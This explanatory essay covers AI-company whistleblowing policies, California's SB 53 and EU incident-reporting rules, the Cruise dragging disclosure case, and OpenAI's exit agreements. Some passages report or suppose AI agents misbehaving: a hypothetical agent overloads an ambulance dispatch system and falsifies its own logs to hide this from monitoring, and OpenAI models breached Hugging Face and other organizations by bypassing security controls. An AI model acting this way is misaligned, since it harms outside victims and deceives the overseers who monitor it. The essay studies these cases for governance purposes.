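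There is a reasonable case for the default. The officer knows the rules better than almost anyone and could probably get the test run the same day. Most breaches are probably honest mistakes. In a 2024 review of its RSP's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between test rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

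Anthropic may well have been sensible to relax the rule it had broken, and it deserves credit for publishing its lapses. But it judged for itself how much those lapses mattered before changing the rule, and an outsider can't easily tell whether such a change is prudent or just convenient.

A simple remedy would be to send every formal report at the same time to a second person who has no part in release decisions. If a company gets 20 reports a year and the second reader spends half an hour on each, this takes 10 hours a year. Anthropic's roughly annual outside review of its procedures could also catch a mishandled report, but perhaps not until months after the launch.

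OpenAI's process has a similar problem at a later stage. The company checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, but the policy doesn't mention a second check before the investigator's findings go to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". If that manager is the vice president who wanted the launch, they get a say in how serious the violation was.

Meta is developing a channel for reporting AI risks that may have the same flaw. It told the Future of Life Institute, for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), that reports will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the director of alignment and risk, and the Chief AI Officer, who presumably also has an interest in launching Meta's models on time.

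### What SB 53 requires of the channel

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company (text reproduced by FindLaw, 2026). These employees can use it to report, in good faith, the same violations and catastrophic dangers that they may report to the state attorney general. The table compares the law's main requirements with the two companies' published promises.

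| SB 53 requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly update to the reporter | One update within 30 days for misconduct; no interval for safety concerns | No interval stated in the RSP |
| Reports and responses go to officers and directors every quarter | No such promise; the Audit Committee may hear of serious misconduct | Quarterly updates to the board |
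| Exception for an accused officer or director | Conflict check before a misconduct case is assigned | A board member receives reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer |

A company with a gap in the table may still be following the law, because it may do more than its policy promises. But employees can't count on that, and they are unlikely to ask for a monthly update if the policy doesn't mention one.

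The tester can ask every month what OpenAI has found and done, even if the company treats the missing test purely as an AI safety concern, provided that she is a covered employee and her report falls under the law. She is probably covered, because testing models for dangerous abilities is part of assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, but most of her colleagues are not. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the people who can use the channel as "a select group of employees". OpenAI's policy doesn't limit its anonymous line to such a group.

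Anthropic's quarterly updates may also fall short of the law, depending on what they contain. SB 53 requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" themselves. A line in a board paper reading "one report, not substantiated" would keep the promise in the RSP but arguably not meet the legal requirement. The directors would also learn nothing from it about a hacking test.

Quarterly reporting is also slow. If a report is equally likely to arrive on any day of the quarter, the directors will see it about 45 days later on average, and sometimes as much as three months later. This may be soon enough to spot a pattern of skipped tests, but it is much too slow for a concern about a model already on sale.

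The exception for accused leaders removes the company's duty to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing, but it doesn't clearly forbid the company to do so. Someone who wants to accuse an executive would be wise to ask who will read the report before including details that reveal who wrote it.

### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's old policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. According to AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version at least partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. AIWI welcomed the deadlines, the larger role for the compliance team and the separate category for AI safety. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy before the recommendations arrived, so the review may not have caused these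 changes.

AIWI also found that OpenAI offers no appeal to someone who disagrees with the outcome and doesn't show how independent the compliance team is of executives and the legal department. When AIWI compared OpenAI's commitments with SB 53, it found none to provide monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, a notice of employees' rights or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The missing notice is probably the least worrying of these gaps, because a company can meet that legal duty by displaying one in the workplace.

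The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has scored these policies three times. Its current method uses 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigations, quality control and AI safety. The institute scores each item from 0 to 10, and gives a 0 if it has no information. Most items come from international whistleblowing standards.

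| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Future of Life Institute gave the November scores before OpenAI and Anthropic issued their 2026 policies, so the July 2026 scores are the ones to use. All five companies remain well below the 8.35 that the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave to ISO 37002, the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems.

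The order of the top three means very little. The totals match an average of the five group scores, and the AI safety group has only four items, so raising one of those items from 0 to 10 adds half a point to a company's total, which is more than the 0.3 points separating Anthropic from OpenAI.

Some of the item scores are also doubtful. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy offers it, and correcting this would raise OpenAI's total to about 5.6. OpenAI also got full marks for two deadlines that apply only to misconduct, and halving those marks would then lower the total to about 5.2. The institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI couldn't find one. AIWI seems to be right, since the policy mentions only that the Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations.

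The scores also depend on what companies reveal. The Future of Life Institute based Google DeepMind's score of 5.6 largely on the company's answers to a survey, because Google DeepMind has no published policy. An employee deciding whether to trust the channel therefore can't check those answers against the policy itself.

The index's most informative result may be that, in July 2026, none of its nine companies scored any points for measuring how well its channel works or for checking for retaliation for at least a year after a case closes. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and reviewing its system, which AIWI called a first among leading AI companies, but the commitment alone doesn't show how well the system works.

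### Whether internal channels work

The best evidence comes from other industries. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million reports that staff at more than 1,000 listed American companies made through internal channels. They compared how actively companies used these channels with the lawsuits the companies later faced.

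*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that companies with heavier use of their internal reporting channels had fewer lawsuits and lower settlements. When use was higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, companies had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlements in the following year. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements. The researchers found no evidence for some managers' fear that active channels lead to more reports to regulators.

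Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, so the researchers think that reports help managers fix problems early and are not mainly a sign of a troubled company. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the study found that companies with weaker governance used their channels less. The channels probably help lower settlements, but nobody can say by how much.

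It is also uncertain how far this applies to AI safety. The reports in the study concerned matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, which investigators have handled for decades. A compliance officer who receives the tester's report may not know whether the missing test was important, and the experts who could explain it may have worked on the launch. The finding about volume probably still applies. A rise from 5 to 15 safety reports in a year gives a board no reason to assume that the models have become more dangerous, but if there are no reports, the board should ask whether staff know about the channel and trust it.

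Figures from the SEC, which pays awards for tips that lead to successful cases, show that insiders tend to report concerns to their own company first. According to AIWI, 75% of the people whose tips led to successful cases in 2021 had done so. The figure doesn't show how often internal channels succeed, because employees whose company fixes the problem usually have no reason to go to the SEC.

AIWI also reports that in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the person had first reported internally. The two percentages describe different groups of people, but if they described the same group, those who reported internally would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who went straight to the SEC. The real ratio could be quite different. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, whereas reporting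 internally exposes the person to that risk.

There is hardly any evidence of this kind from AI companies. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice to survey staff anonymously and have at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entries on the nine companies' reporting cultures cite no such survey. They rely on public disputes and resignations, which reveal little about employees who reported something and got a good answer, or those who kept quiet.

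The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if the company's lawyers handle the reports. That advice makes sense for someone who has found a fraud and wants the government to prosecute it. It suits the tester less well because she mainly wants the test run, and her company can do that tomorrow while a regulator might need months. For a skipped test that looks like a mistake, the internal channel is probably the best place to start.

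If she thinks a senior executive had the record falsified, the risk to her is much greater and the company is less likely to investigate properly. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern, partly because some federal protections don't cover people who report only inside the company. She would do well to see one before filing, while she can still choose what to put in the report and who receives it.

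## Telling regulators and victims about an incident

The model may hurt somebody while the company is still investigating a report like the tester's. Lawyers and safety staff then have to establish what happened, decide whether the law requires a report, and tell the authorities in time. They also have to correct any earlier company statements that turn out to be wrong. People forget this last step most easily, and forgetting it was one reason the robotaxi company Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars in California.

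### Which incidents a company must report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Kodama and Chen list four kinds:

- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
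- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. This doesn't count in a test designed to provoke deception, and under the statute it has to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law requires this report, but it does not require OpenAI's referrals of dangerous users.

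The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets deadlines for reporting "serious incidents". The deadline depends on the type of harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | EU Code: first report to the European AI Office | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if the incident is one of the four kinds |
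| Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | 15 days if it leads to death or injury through access to the weights |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days if the cause is on California's list |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days for injuries with a listed cause |

The European and Californian lists of reportable incidents differ. If a chatbot's bad medical advice kills one patient, the developer would probably have to tell the European AI Office but not California, because nobody lost control of the model. Under California's law, SB 53, a developer might also not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone, unless the agent deceived the developer in the process.

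California asks for little detail in an incident report. According to the law's text, as published on Counsel Stack, the report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. The EU asks for the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. It also asks for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

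Californians can't get the incident reports through public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed, and will start producing a summary report in 2027. This secrecy should make lawyers less nervous about reporting candidly. But a company can also meet its duty to the state without the victims learning anything, so somebody has to tell them separately.

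### A worked timeline

In a hypothetical incident, a California developer's research agent overloads the computers that an ambulance service in Lyon uses to send out crews. The agent also writes false entries in its own log to hide the overload from the developer's monitoring. An engineer notices at 9 a.m. on day 0.

| Day | What happens | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer stops the agent, but some emergency calls still aren't getting through | Call the ambulance service immediately |
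| 1, 9 a.m. | Crews are still arriving late | SB 53's 24-hour limit for telling an authority that can respond |
| 2 | The service is working again, but nobody knows why the agent did it | First EU report, for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 4 | The service says that a patient died waiting for an ambulance | Tell the AI Office now; day 10 is the latest safe date |
| 15 | Engineers have a likely cause | SB 53 report, including the death |
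| 30 | Work on a fix continues | EU update, four weeks after the first report |
| 40 | The developer finishes the fix and closes the incident | The 60 days for the final report begin |
| 100 | | Final EU report |

On day 0, a lawyer may doubt that the false log entries show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If they don't, SB 53's 24-hour rule might not apply yet, but settling this could easily take two days. It is better to report anyway, because people in Lyon may be dying and a large developer that wrongly stays silent risks a fine. An unnecessary report takes a few hours of staff time.

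A regulator can also dispute the date of discovery. Suppose the monitoring system had flagged a false log entry ten days earlier, and a junior engineer had read the alert but done nothing about it. California might argue that the company discovered the incident then, leaving five days to report it instead of 15. A careful company counts from when any employee first understood what had happened, even if the general counsel heard much later.

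For incidents from January 1, 2027, developers will also have to meet the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act, which would fall on day 3 in this example.

### Who at Cruise knew about the dragging

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

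Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise's staff had told the authorities. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise (2024) published their report even though every page was marked privileged. Luu, whose notes include the report's hour-by-hour timeline, points out that technology companies rarely publish an investigation in this much detail.

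| Time on October 3 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issues a press statement saying that the Nissan caused the accident |
| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video showing the dragging is ready, but the system alerts nobody for four hours |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, an engineering director, tells a chat channel with 77 members that the car drove on after the impact |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
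| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss it and decide not to change the press statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff meet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator |
| 11:30 a.m. | Staff meet California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report with NHTSA |
| 3:30 p.m. | Staff meet San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials |

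Cruise's own staff didn't volunteer the dragging in any of these meetings or in the written report.

Early press reports had blamed Cruise for the whole accident. Its leaders had a fair complaint, but they were so desperate to correct the reports that they neglected everything else. The communications team was still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact hours after senior members of the team knew this was false. One reason the leaders gave for not changing the press statement was that editing it would hurt Cruise's credibility. On October 13, a lawyer finally objected to the line about the car stopping.

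### The meetings with regulators

Six people from Cruise's legal, government-affairs and engineering staff spent part of the morning preparing for the NHTSA meeting. According to notes from the session, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, thought the dragging was the "biggest issue" and that Cruise would have to explain it. But the team planned to explain it only if someone asked. Wood would play the full video, which would "speak for itself", and the regulators would raise whatever concerned them.

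Wood's home internet connection kept failing during the meeting. At least two people who were there said he paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. The regulators didn't ask about the dragging because they hadn't seen it. Shortly afterwards, Andrew Rubenstein, another Cruise lawyer, wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but nobody called to say what it showed.

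The same thing happened at the DMV meeting an hour later. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, was in the room with the DMV's director but says he didn't yet know about the dragging. Two employees later told investigators they had heard that a colleague came out of the meeting relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and didn't get the full video from Cruise until October 13.

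The video played properly for the city officials that afternoon. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees in that meeting were seeing the video for the first time.

Cruise's plan could work only if the internet connection was good and the audience was paying attention. If Fenrick or Rubenstein had said, "After the first stop, our car dragged the woman about 20 feet," neither would have been necessary.

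### The written reports

A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging wrote the first report to NHTSA. On the form, NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". He sent his draft to Fenrick, Rubenstein and a communications director less than three hours after the meeting in which Fenrick had identified the biggest issue. Someone changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody suggested adding the dragging.

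For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked three colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he hadn't heard how she was. The paralegal took this to mean there was no news of any kind and reported that there were no updates. NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates that report October 11, five days after Forbes published a story about the dragging.

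Cruise first described the dragging in one of these reports on November 3. General Motors had pressed for the disclosure, and Bleich told staff to be "complete and accurate". Rubenstein still thought the disclosure unnecessary because a separate recall notice would cover the dragging.

The omissions mattered for other people on the road. On the afternoon of October 3, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet out of service until they could fix the software. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare event. They may have been right that such accidents were rare, but the DMV couldn't check their judgment without knowing what the car had done, and driverless cars with the same fault stayed on California's roads for three more weeks.

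### Penalties, and whether Cruise meant to mislead

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the car's behavior and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicle systems, and most of the fines came later.

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, with at least two years of extra reporting and meetings |
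| Federal prosecutors | $500,000, with prosecution deferred for three years on conditions |

The commission fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. The three fines total about $2.1 million, probably far less than the company lost by closing its driverless service. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce that December. It also settled with the injured woman, according to a report mentioned in ABC7 News' *Cruise fined for delaying report on SF robotaxi dragging incident* (2024).

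Quinn Emanuel's lawyers concluded that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

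The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the charge concerns the written report, while most of the evidence of good faith concerns the video. A company that wanted to hide the dragging is unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But by noon several people knew the video had failed, and having acted in good faith at 9 a.m. doesn't excuse their saying nothing then. The law firm, which Cruise was paying and which interviewed no regulators, also had some reason to be lenient about intent. I think the plan was probably honest and the failure to correct it afterwards was a choice, even if nobody said so.

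Luu argues that Cruise's conduct was normal for the technology industry, and probably more open than that of most large companies. If so, AI companies that hire from that industry can expect their own staff to behave the same way after an accident unless they are trained to act differently.

### OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on July 16, 2026, without knowing whose AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

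OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report once it had finished a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee. Executives at other AI companies wanted details sooner. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions at a press event on July 23 because the investigation was still going on.

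The technical report came out 36 days after the first statement, on August 26. It disclosed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack and that its agents had also reached other companies' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

*Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its models. The company sent notices where a model had bypassed security controls or "may have impaired" an online service. Notifying organizations before impairment is confirmed is sensible, because they can often check their own systems faster than OpenAI can.

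California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. The subpoena demands more information about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena isn't a finding that OpenAI broke the law. Because SB 53 reports are confidential, the public can't check the state's files to see whether OpenAI filed one about the attack.

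### Early and incomplete, or late and complete

A company that speaks early will get some things wrong. In its first notice, Hugging Face described limited access to internal data and said it was still assessing the effect on customers. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company published a much fuller account on July 27 and later corrected the length of the attack, its description of the data and the role of an outside party. Early mistakes can hurt innocent people, for example if a company names the wrong culprit. A public statement can also reveal a weakness to attackers before anyone has fixed it.

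Victims can't protect themselves while a company waits for the full story, although waiting avoids most of these errors and gives regulators and reporters a single account they can rely on. Suppose an agent has broken into 100 organizations, and each one that doesn't know has a 1% chance per day of losing a further $200,000. If the company spent 28 days confirming the list before telling anyone, about 25 of them would suffer that loss, for a total of about $5 million. If it instead warned 200 organizations immediately and half of the warnings were false alarms costing $10,000 each, the total cost would be $1 million.

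Early notice is usually better for victims, even when many of the warnings are wrong. The case for delaying the public explanation of how an attack worked is much stronger, since most readers can't do anything with it and some might copy the attack. A company can warn the victims privately on the first day and publish the technical account after the fix.

The ambulance service in Lyon could get a notice like this on day 0:

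> One of our AI agents has been overloading your dispatch system since about 6 a.m. We stopped it at 9:20. We don't yet know whether it read or changed patient records. Please check this morning's calls for delays. We will write again by noon tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

Telling regulators and victims that the agent caused the problem admits something the company already knows, though a lawyer might worry that it admits fault before all the facts are known. Regulators and prosecutors penalized Cruise for leaving out facts its staff already had, and none of the fines was for an honest early mistake.

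A company that discloses early has to keep track of what it has said. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or safety officer and a regulatory lawyer approve every accident report, and that Cruise file amendments as it learns more. It would also help if one person kept a list of everyone the company has told, what it told them and when. When Wood posted his message at 3:45 a.m., that person at Cruise would have had a press statement to correct and, by the afternoon, two regulators to call.

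## Taking a concern outside the company

More than 100 people at Cruise attended the 6 a.m. meeting that discussed the dragging. Any of them could have phoned California's DMV before it met the company, but apparently nobody did. Making a call like that may be harder for an employee of an AI company, because the danger may be legal and the best evidence of it is often a trade secret.

The table lists an employee's main choices in California, roughly from the least exposed to the most.

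| Route | What the law protects | What confidentiality still covers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Reports of lawbreaking; for some staff, also reports of catastrophic danger | Secrets the regulator doesn't need | Retaliation that takes years to fight in court |
| Legislator | Testimony about lawbreaking to a body holding an inquiry; other contact is uncertain | Most secrets, outside such testimony | A dispute over whether the law applied |
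| Outside adviser | Confidential talks with one's own lawyer; very little with anyone else | Nearly everything, except with the lawyer | Dismissal if the adviser is careless |
| Press | Almost nothing | Everything the employee agreed to keep secret | Dismissal and a lawsuit |
| Resignation with a public warning | Almost nothing | The same secrets, after leaving | Loss of pay, unvested shares and perhaps a visa |

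The safest first step, as with a risky internal report, is to see an independent lawyer before copying documents or contacting anyone else. AIWI helps AI staff find free legal advice.

Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity may not cover a researcher who describes a secret training method to explain why a lawful model is frightening.

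Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who takes a concern to a legislator. SB 53 protects some reports to a "federal authority", but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the act doesn't define the phrase, which may leave out members of Congress. California's general whistleblower law covers testimony to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing. An employee is therefore probably safer answering a committee's questions about lawbreaking than phoning a senator's office.

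### Whom California protects

Any employee in California may report a suspected breach of SB 53 to a government agency, because the state's general whistleblower law covers all suspected lawbreaking. For example, the company may have broken a promise in its safety framework or failed to report an incident.

Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder, because SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who do this, meaning those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. This could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

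The danger also has to reach SB 53's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people might qualify, though nobody knows how small a risk can be and still count as "material". A near-certainty of killing 40 people wouldn't qualify, even though the expected number of deaths is four times as high. A chatbot that kills 500 people in separate conversations wouldn't qualify either, because the deaths don't occur in a single incident. The definition also leaves out a huge cyberattack that a model carries out on a person's orders, because it covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

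A covered employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly good position in court. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, the employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can intervene before trial, taking into account whether the retaliation would frighten other staff, and an appeal doesn't suspend the judge's order. The company may also have to pay the employee's legal fees.

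The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

Under SB 53, a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief that something is wrong to use the company's anonymous line, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. If an employee reports a hunch and the company then identifies and punishes them, they may have no claim under the act.

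Even a fully protected report may achieve little if the danger breaks no law, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on it. This is a good reason to look for a broken promise or a false statement before reporting. An agency can do more with a report that the company skipped a test it promised in writing than with a report that its model is too dangerous.

### New York and the European Union

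New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law is broader than California's. It protects employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. They normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors and job applicants. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. That matters in AI because both partners in a couple often work in the industry, as the Institute for Law & AI notes about the San Francisco area. The directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Insiders can send evidence to the European AI Office through an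 encrypted tool opened in November 2025, and can answer the office's questions without giving their names.

Unlike California's law, the directive also protects some people who go to the press. They qualify if they reported to the authorities first and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can also go straight to the press if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so it gives little help to someone reporting a danger that is legal. An employee in San Francisco also can't count on it to stop an American company from firing her.

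### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal whistleblower law for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. By then, 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. Also in June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither the bill nor the amendment had become law by August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) urged Congress to pass a stronger version in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

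The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face as an example. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen it and warned the government might have had no protection, because the attack was unlikely to reach SB 53's threshold and the employee might not have been able to name a law OpenAI was breaking.

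The bill would also cover contractors and reports to members of Congress, and would entitle a successful plaintiff to reinstatement and double back pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but would change several parts. They are most worried about a phrase that limits protection to dangers the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could cite almost any response as a defense. They are right to object, because a whistleblower usually knows much more about the danger than about management's private response to it.

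Double back pay may also fall short of what an employee loses. For example, a hypothetical researcher earns $300,000 in salary and $1.5 million in vesting shares each year. If the company fires the researcher and a court takes a year to order reinstatement, double back pay on the salary comes to $600,000, a third of the $1.8 million lost. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity because courts disagree about whether back pay includes unvested shares.

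Other bills have moved faster but don't necessarily help whistleblowers. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a draft called the Great American AI Act included protections for them, but the FRONTIER Act that followed in July 2026 dropped them. By early December, Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two rival bills to consider. All three would set up a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Insiders worried about a danger that breaks no law could then at least report it to an official able to act on it.

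### The law applied to three people

Suppose a safety researcher, a product manager and a contractor who tests models all work for a large AI developer in California. They all know that the company skipped a test its published framework promises, that it is about to release a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that it sells a medical chatbot whose errors could kill a dozen patients. The release and the chatbot are both legal. The table shows whether California's whistleblower laws protect each of them for telling the state attorney general.

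| | Skipped test | Weapons risk | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product manager | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Contractor | Probably not | Probably not | No |

The product manager could become a covered employee if the job includes managing the risk of critical incidents, so having that responsibility in writing would help. Otherwise, the manager's best option is probably to tell the safety researcher about the weapons risk. Colleagues routinely discuss such things at work, and the researcher can then make a protected report.

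Contractors have the weakest position, even though AI companies often hire them for this kind of testing. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, but the final law doesn't. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat the arrangement as employment, but it is risky to rely on that when deciding whether to make a report.

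If the federal bill passed, it would protect all three people when they reported the weapons risk and the medical chatbot, provided the company had failed to respond appropriately. But the bill covers only violations of federal law, so it wouldn't protect a report about the skipped test, which breaches a state law. The contractor would still have no clear protection for reporting the skipped test, although it is the easiest violation to prove.

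An evaluator who works for an outside testing organization would be worse off than the contractor. The federal bill covers a company's own employees and contractors, and the evaluator is neither. After an unwelcome report, the developer could also end the organization's access to the developer's models, and this threat might make the organization's managers nervous about what their staff disclose.

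### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams. The company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and he refused, although he expected to lose vested shares worth about $1.7 million to $2 million. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

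Departing staff who signed also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, which kept the restriction hidden. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017 without the public learning of them, and more than 500 people may have signed. The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox in May 2024.

OpenAI responded within three hours by contacting Kokotajlo. The next day, Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and wouldn't do so. He apologized and said he hadn't known about the clause that threatened those shares. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the clause and approved it. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from those terms, except where the promise not to criticize was mutual.

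Even if OpenAI never used the clause to take anyone's shares, the threat may have silenced hundreds of people, because they would have had to risk a fortune to find out whether the company would carry it out.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to create anonymous reporting channels, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed. Five signatories still worked at the two companies, and four of them signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

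Much of what the letter asked for has since happened, at least on paper. Anthropic dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements and said it wouldn't enforce the old ones. The reporting policies at both companies have improved, and SB 53 forbids any contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. But it doesn't protect public criticism, so an AI company could still offer departing staff extra money not to criticize it publicly. Some of the signatories also asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules, but the outcome has never become public.

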